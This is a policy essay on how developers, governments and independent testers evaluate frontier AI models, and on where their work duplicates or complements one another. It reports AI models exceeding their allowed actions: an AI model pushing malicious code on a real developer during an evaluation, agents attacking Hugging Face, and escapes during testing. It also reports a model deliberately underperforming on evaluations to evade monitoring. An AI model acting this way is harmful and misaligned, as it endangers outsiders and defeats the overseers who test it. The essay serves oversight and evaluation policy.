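By late 2026 a developer, two or three governments and several independent groups may all test the same frontier model around its release. Critics of the patchwork call this duplication, and defenders call it a second opinion. A second evaluation is valuable if it looks for the danger in a different way rather than repeating the first. So far most outside testers have used their own tests, and some have found problems that the developer had not fixed or expected. Outside testers have lacked time, specialists and suitable access to models more than they have lacked money.

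### Seven checks on one model

A company that releases a large model in the United States and Europe faces up to seven kinds of check. Its own tests are by far the biggest. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself, according to the model's system card, the safety report published with it. For chemical and biological weapons alone, Anthropic had experts and non-experts test how far the model could help them design a weapon, ran a 16-hour exercise for teams of biologists, and gave the model five automated tests. It repeated many of these on several versions of the model during training. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists a similar program for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability to improve AI systems.

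The American and British governments test models by agreement with developers. The United States asks for models 30 days before release, and its testing body, CAISI, concentrates on national security. Britain's AISI has no fixed period and has widened the range of what it tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has separate sections on AISI's tests of the model's alignment (whether it reliably does what its developer intends) and its monitorability (how well people can follow its reasoning to catch misbehavior).

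The European Union mostly asks for documents. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, and companies that signed the Code of Practice send the AI Office a report on the model's risks around launch. The Commission can also evaluate the model itself, but has no fixed date for doing so. Anthropic uses one compliance framework for both California's law and the EU Code, so this paperwork duplicates less work than critics suggest.

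The Illinois audits start in 2028 and happen once a year, however many models a company releases. They check compliance and do not include model testing, although Levi and colleagues note that the auditor must have technical expertise in frontier safety.

Developers also hire or invite independent evaluators. At least three tested GPT-6 Astra: SecureBio for biology, Irregular for cybersecurity and Apollo Research for alignment.

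| Check | Who does it | Time allowed | Does it repeat another test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company tests | The developer's staff | Throughout training | The others build on these or check them |
| US government testing | CAISI | 30 days before release, voluntary | Same subjects as the company, with a focus on national security |
| UK government testing | AISI | Whatever the developer agrees to | Partly; AISI builds its own simulated networks |
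| EU documentation | The developer writes, the AI Office reads | Around launch | No new test |
| EU evaluation | The AI Office or experts it appoints | No fixed period | Depends on what the Commission chooses to test |
| Illinois audit | An independent auditor | Yearly from 2028 | No; it covers compliance |
| Outside evaluation | SecureBio, Irregular, Apollo Research, METR and others | Days to weeks | Partly; developers also use some of SecureBio's tests |

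Only five of the seven involve running the model, and the EU evaluation may never happen for a given model. Cybersecurity has the most testers, so it is the best place to look for wasted effort. OpenAI, Irregular and AISI all ran cyber tests on GPT-6 Astra, but they measured different things.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* used 226 challenges built on real systems and grouped by predicted difficulty. The model solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Britain's AISI describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its builders reviewed the design for security and planted no weaknesses, so a model has to find a real one that they overlooked. Both Astra models solved it when tested without their cyber safeguards. A regulator worried about attacks on well-run companies would learn more from AISI's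 result. Irregular's is more useful for forecasting next year's models because it helps measure how fast cyber skill is growing.

AISI published its result on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and three months after GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may have seen the findings earlier, but other governments could not use them to decide how to prepare for the launch.

### What outside testers found

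SecureBio, which studies biological risks from AI, has published the clearest case of an outsider finding a flaw before release. OpenAI gave it access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). One of SecureBio's benchmarks asks a model to help get dangerous genetic sequences past the screening that DNA suppliers use. OpenAI trains the model to refuse such requests and uses separate classifiers to block them.

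With the classifiers off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request in this benchmark, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1 percent. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. OpenAI might have noticed the problem later in its own checks, but SecureBio found it early enough to leave time for a fix.

A tester with ordinary access would have missed the flaw, because classifiers blocked every request throughout in the versions with full safeguards. SecureBio saw it only because OpenAI provided several versions of the same model, including one with no biological safeguards. The flaw mattered because attackers sometimes get around classifiers and developers can switch them off for trusted customers. When ENISA or another agency tests a model, the version it receives may matter more than the number of people it assigns.

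AISI made its discovery by accident in July, when Mythos 5 tried to push malicious code on a real software developer during an evaluation. AISI had given the model internet access to match an attacker's tools. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic had earlier rated Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, as posing very low alignment risk. By November the rating had risen to "low", and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

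Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulations for AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other developers' models behaved similarly, though less often. A company testing only its own models could not easily have made that comparison, but AISI has agreements with several developers.

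Anthropic did its own analysis, which is how a second opinion should work. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80 percent of Anthropic's simulation runs and Mythos 5.1 in about 30 percent. Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behavior. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a comparable test, which measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is allowed to do. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48.2 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0.0 percent. A zero on OpenAI's own test is encouraging, but it would mean more if another evaluator got the same result in a setting OpenAI had not seen.

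The July incident is also an argument against adding testers. AISI's evaluation put outsiders at risk, and the best-known AI hacks of the summer all began in evaluations. If, for illustration, each round of dangerous-capability testing had a 1 percent chance of an escape, six independent rounds would have about a 5.9 percent chance of at least one. Additional evaluators therefore have to provide enough new information to justify the added risk, and they need their own secure facilities.

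### How much a second evaluator adds

Suppose, hypothetically, that two evaluators each have a 70 percent chance of finding a dangerous capability in a model. One evaluator alone would miss it 30 percent of the time. If the two work independently, both would miss it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of the time.

Now suppose the second evaluator simply copies the first one's result half the time, perhaps because it is short of staff. The general formula is

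chance that both miss = m × [c + (1 − c) × m]

where m is each evaluator's chance of missing the capability and c is how often the second copies the first. With m = 0.3 and c = 0.5, both miss 19.5 percent of the time. If it always copies, the chance is 30 percent, and the second evaluation has added nothing.

| Second evaluator (all numbers invented) | Chance that nobody finds the capability |
|---|---|
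| None, or one that always copies | 30% |
| Finds it 70% of the time, but copies half the time | 19.5% |
| Finds it only 50% of the time, using an independent test | 15% |
| Finds it 70% of the time, using an independent test | 9% |

A mediocre evaluator with a different test is more useful than a good one that copies half the time, because an independent test would need only a 35 percent chance of success to match the half-copied one. This favors a patchwork in which governments design their own evaluations over one in which they all ask for the same results.

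Evaluators can also duplicate each other's work unknowingly by using the same tests. Anthropic's automated biology tests include the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about laboratory work, and a DNA screening test. SecureBio created or helped create both, and it uses versions of them on OpenAI's models. If the questions share a blind spot, it affects both the company's result and the outside evaluator's. SecureBio has since written a version of the virology test that is harder to answer by shortcuts, which suggests that shortcuts worked on some of the older questions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 percent on both versions, so shortcuts probably did not inflate its score much.

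A model could also defeat every evaluator at once. OpenAI found that when researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. If there were a 10 percent chance that a model hid a capability from everyone, and two independent evaluators each caught it 70 percent of the time otherwise, both would miss it about 18 percent of the time (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.09). Adding more evaluators of the same kind could never bring that below 10 percent, but other kinds of evidence might, such as examining the model's internal workings or watching it during ordinary use.

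False alarms also add up. If each of two evaluators wrongly flags a safe model 5 percent of the time, at least one will do so 9.75 percent of the time. This does little harm when evaluators only advise the developer. It would do more harm if any one of them could stop a release, and the standard of proof would then need to be stricter as more evaluators held a veto.

### Scores that depend on the scoring

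Two evaluators can give the same model the same questions and report different scores because they treat refusals differently. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), OpenAI counted refusals as successes in some capability tests of GPT-6 Astra, assuming that a model that refuses may well know the answer. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its calculation. Anthropic avoids much of the problem by testing an earlier version without safeguards, although it notes that even this version occasionally refused or underperformed.

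Suppose a model gets 100 questions, refuses 40, and answers 36 of the remaining 60 correctly.

| How the evaluator treats refusals | Score |
|---|---|
| As correct answers | 76% |
| Leaves them out | 60% |
| As wrong answers | 36% |

A government whose rule triggers at 50 percent would act on two of these scores but not the third. Counting refusals as correct is the cautious choice for a capability test because it makes the model look more dangerous. Without a note on the method, a regulator comparing two companies could easily rank them in the wrong order.

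Developers often leave such details out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) scored reports against STREAM, a checklist of what a reader needs to know about a chemical or biological test. OpenAI's report on its o3 model fully or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any evaluation. Developers sometimes reported the same benchmark in different ways. The models compared are old by now, but the Commission's staff would have the same trouble with current reports unless developers have become more thorough.

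Governments ran into similar problems when they tested models together. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published joint results for an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each used its own cyber exercises. On the American set of 40 public challenges, the model did slightly worse than the best comparison model, while on the British set of 47 it did better at the easier levels. The results are compatible, but each alone would have given a different impression of whether the new model had advanced.

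The same month, ten governments and the institutes they had founded launched an international network. In its first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its academic knowledge, whether it invented facts when summarizing, and its performance in several languages. They reported that small differences in method, and in how each team tuned the model for the test, could change the results. Later exercises in 2025 covered more languages and AI agents, and the participants focused more on testing methods than on scores.

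None of these exercises involved an unreleased frontier model or a joint decision about release, so they are better evidence about measurement than about whether governments could agree under pressure. They suggest that evaluators should run one common test first, to learn whether their methods match, and then run their own.

### What evaluators run short of

Evaluators are most obviously short of time. Apollo Research had roughly three days to test GPT-6 Astra, according to the software company MindStudio. SecureBio had longer with GPT-6.2 Astra. It delivered preliminary findings after four days, received updated versions a week later, and finished 18 days after it started, four days before the release. Both had less than the EU's Code of Practice gives as an example of enough time for most evaluations, which is at least 20 working days.

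More testing time before release would not catch every problem. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the American security think tank IST, notes that Anthropic saw the model's most worrying behavior only after staff had begun using it under monitoring. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider use inside the company, but acknowledged that long-running tasks on a network were hard to test in that time. A fourth evaluator with three days would probably miss the same behavior as the first three, but one evaluator with three months of access to internal logs might catch it.

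Specialists are scarce too, particularly in Brussels. The unit that will evaluate models for the Commission had 36 people when its powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one for each of the more than 30 companies that received information requests in August. If a thorough evaluation takes six people one month, the four or more major models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in September would have occupied at least 24 of the 36 full time, leaving at most 12 for all other developers.

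Estimates in the spring of 2026 put CAISI's budget at about $15 million, compared with AISI's £100 million. The sums may not cover the same period, but the difference is large. More money would help CAISI, and the AI companies could easily pay for more testing. In the short run, though, a bigger budget won't increase the number of people who understand both virology and AI agents, and they can often earn more at the companies they would be testing.

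Even a well-funded evaluator may have to pause its work. After the July incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and redesigned some tests with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By 1 October it could resume most of its work. Anthropic also paused some external cyber evaluations. AISI's pause overlapped with the releases of Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Irregular was still working then, whereas a world that depended on AISI alone would have had less cyber testing at the busiest point of the year.

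Most countries have no evaluator of their own. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led an assessment of 24 countries for the World Internet Conference, a body based in China. Using public information up to the end of August, they found that most countries had set up institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and at checking compliance. They want countries to coordinate evaluations so that the evidence is comparable and other experts can review it. A country without its own testers has only other people's evaluations to use, and it needs a way to judge whether to trust them.

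Auditors may be the next shortage. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start date for Illinois's audits gave the field about a year and a half to build expertise. Wilson Sonsini reports that developers must give auditors all materials reasonably necessary for the work. The people qualified to review those materials could often be testing models instead. An audit might slightly lower safety if it took five specialists away from evaluation to confirm that a company had followed its own documents. This is a narrower and more plausible version of the complaint about paperwork.

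### Three reviews in a row or at once

The delay depends more on whether reviews overlap than on how many there are. Suppose three governments each want 30 days with a model. The reviews take 90 days if each government waits for the previous one to finish, but 30 if all three start together.

The difference grows when a reviewer finds a flaw. Suppose the last reviewer finds one at the end of its 30 days, the developer needs ten days to fix it, and each government needs ten more to check the new version.

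| Case (all numbers invented) | One after another | At the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody finds a problem | 90 days | 30 days |
| One reviewer finds a flaw at the end | 90 + 10 + 30 = 130 days | 30 + 10 + 10 = 50 days |

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later. Anthropic took 69 days to go from Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2. A 90-day sequence of evaluations would not have finished before the next model was ready. Each company would also have been using its unreleased model internally throughout, when European law may not cover it.

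Delay can also hurt defenders, because it leaves them less time to use a new model before open-weight models catch up. AISI recently measured the open-weight lag at four to seven months for cyber skills. A long review does less harm when a model helps mainly with biological weapons, because such a model is less useful to defenders.

Parallel reviews demand more of the developer, which must support three teams at once and give each one suitable versions of the model. They also create more places from which a model or a finding could leak. The reported White House practice of having American officials review models first avoids some of these problems, but it means the reviews happen one after another.

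Governments could keep most of the benefit of a second opinion by starting their evaluations at the same time and recording their own conclusions before seeing anyone else's. They would then exchange results and look again at anything only one team had found. If they exchanged results from the first day, a short-staffed institute would be tempted to adopt its neighbor's answer, and the chance that everyone missed the danger would rise from 9 percent back toward 30.

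### Thalidomide and the Boeing 737 MAX

Drug regulation has a famous case of one national regulator disagreeing with the rest. The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and it went on sale in more than 40 countries, where many women took it for morning sickness. In September 1960 the American company Merrell applied to sell it in the United States. US law then allowed a new drug onto the market after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected.

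Frances Kelsey, who had recently joined the agency, found the safety evidence inadequate and declared the application incomplete. Each time the company sent more, the review period started again. She then read a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug for a long time, and asked whether it was safe in pregnancy. In November 1961 the German doctor Widukind Lenz linked the drug to severe birth defects, and Grünenthal withdrew it. More than 10,000 children worldwide were born with such defects. The United States had 17 known cases, mostly from tablets that Merrell had handed out to doctors.

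Kelsey had the power to withhold a drug and asked a question that others had not, without running any experiments. A common rule that accepted the German judgment would have put thalidomide in American pharmacies in 1960. The FDA's refusal kept Americans safe because a drug harms the people who take it, but refusing an AI model does not stop attacks from abroad. Kelsey also had time to wait for the evidence from abroad, which took 14 months to arrive.

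Aviation shows what can happen when regulators rely on one another. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, having delegated much of the checking to Boeing's staff. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepted the aircraft later that month, relying largely on the American work, as the agreement between them allowed. New software called MCAS could push the plane's nose down if a single sensor gave a faulty reading. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. An international panel convened by the FAA concluded that FAA staff had not assessed MCAS as a complete system, partly because Boeing's information about it was scattered.

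EASA then insisted on its own review of the aircraft's critical systems, not only MCAS. It cleared the MAX in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. It let pilots silence a false stall warning that the FAA wanted left on, and barred them from using the autopilot for certain high-precision landings. Boeing also agreed to develop an additional way to calculate the angle that the faulty sensor measures. The ten-week delay was short compared with the FAA's 20-month grounding. Nobody can show that a separate European review in 2017 would have found the flaw, since EASA would have been working from the same scattered documents.

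Outside evaluators of AI models depend on developers for model versions, advice on getting the best performance from them, and knowledge of what went wrong in training. If five regulators all relied on the same incomplete system card, they would be in much the same position as EASA in 2017.

### Accepting another country's tests

Mutual recognition can cover another regulator's tests or its approvals. Accepting tests is the smaller step, because a regulator can still draw its own conclusion from a foreign laboratory's measurements. A regulator that accepts an approval leaves the decision to someone else, as with the EU's passport for crypto firms.

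The United States and the EU already have an arrangement of the first kind for medicines. Both used to inspect the same drug factories. They signed an agreement in 1998 to accept each other's inspections, but for years they could not agree that their inspectors were equally good. Starting in 2014, teams from each side examined how the other worked, and in 2017 the two sides agreed on a new version. The FDA approved national inspectorates in stages, beginning with eight in November 2017 and finishing with Slovakia in July 2019. Inspectors no longer have to repeat most visits to each other's factories and can spend more time in other parts of the world. Either side can still inspect a factory itself when it has reason to, and each still decides separately whether to approve a drug.

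The arrangement took more than 20 years from the first signature to full operation, including about five years of serious work. AI evaluators would start with less in common. Drug inspectors check factories against established manufacturing standards, but there is no agreed standard for testing whether a model can evade control. SecureBio already reviews its own work against AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent assessments that an association of AI evaluators developed. A shared reporting standard like this is a realistic first step. Governments would then have to watch one another's tests before relying on the results.

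Facts are the easiest thing to share: which version a team tested, with which safeguards, for how long, how the team treated refusals, and what the model did. If AISI finds a way around a model's safeguards, the Commission could confirm in an afternoon that the method works, then look for another instead of spending a month finding the same one. Secrecy rules and export controls can block such sharing, so an agreement would need to settle in advance which findings evaluators may exchange.

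Common evaluation software and a common set of basic tests would free small institutes from building everything themselves and would show whether their methods agree. But if every government used only the common tests, they would all miss the same problems, and a developer could train its models to pass. Each evaluator should therefore keep some tests private and retire any that leak.

Judgments about whether a model is safe enough to release should stay separate, because evaluators can agree on the facts and still disagree about safety. Anthropic treats a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress, caused by AI itself, as one sign that a model has crossed a serious threshold. In September it saw no such doubling. Mowshowitz reports that in November METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic still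 judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected. The estimate is just below a factor of 2 and its upper end is well above it, so the decision depends on how much uncertainty a company or government is willing to accept.

Such choices are hard to contest if they look like technical details. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make them, such as how to count refusals, when to stop testing, and how much loss of monitorability to accept. Developers would have to explain each choice, and the Office could compare companies without setting a single answer for all of them. Other governments could use the same list and reach their own conclusions, so a developer would need to write only one set of explanations.

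The Illinois audits would be a simpler place to try mutual recognition. The three state laws are so alike that an auditor who confirms that a company followed its safety framework has checked nearly the same thing for all three. California and New York could accept the Illinois report, keep the right to ask for more, and use the savings for outside testing of models, which none of the three laws now requires.
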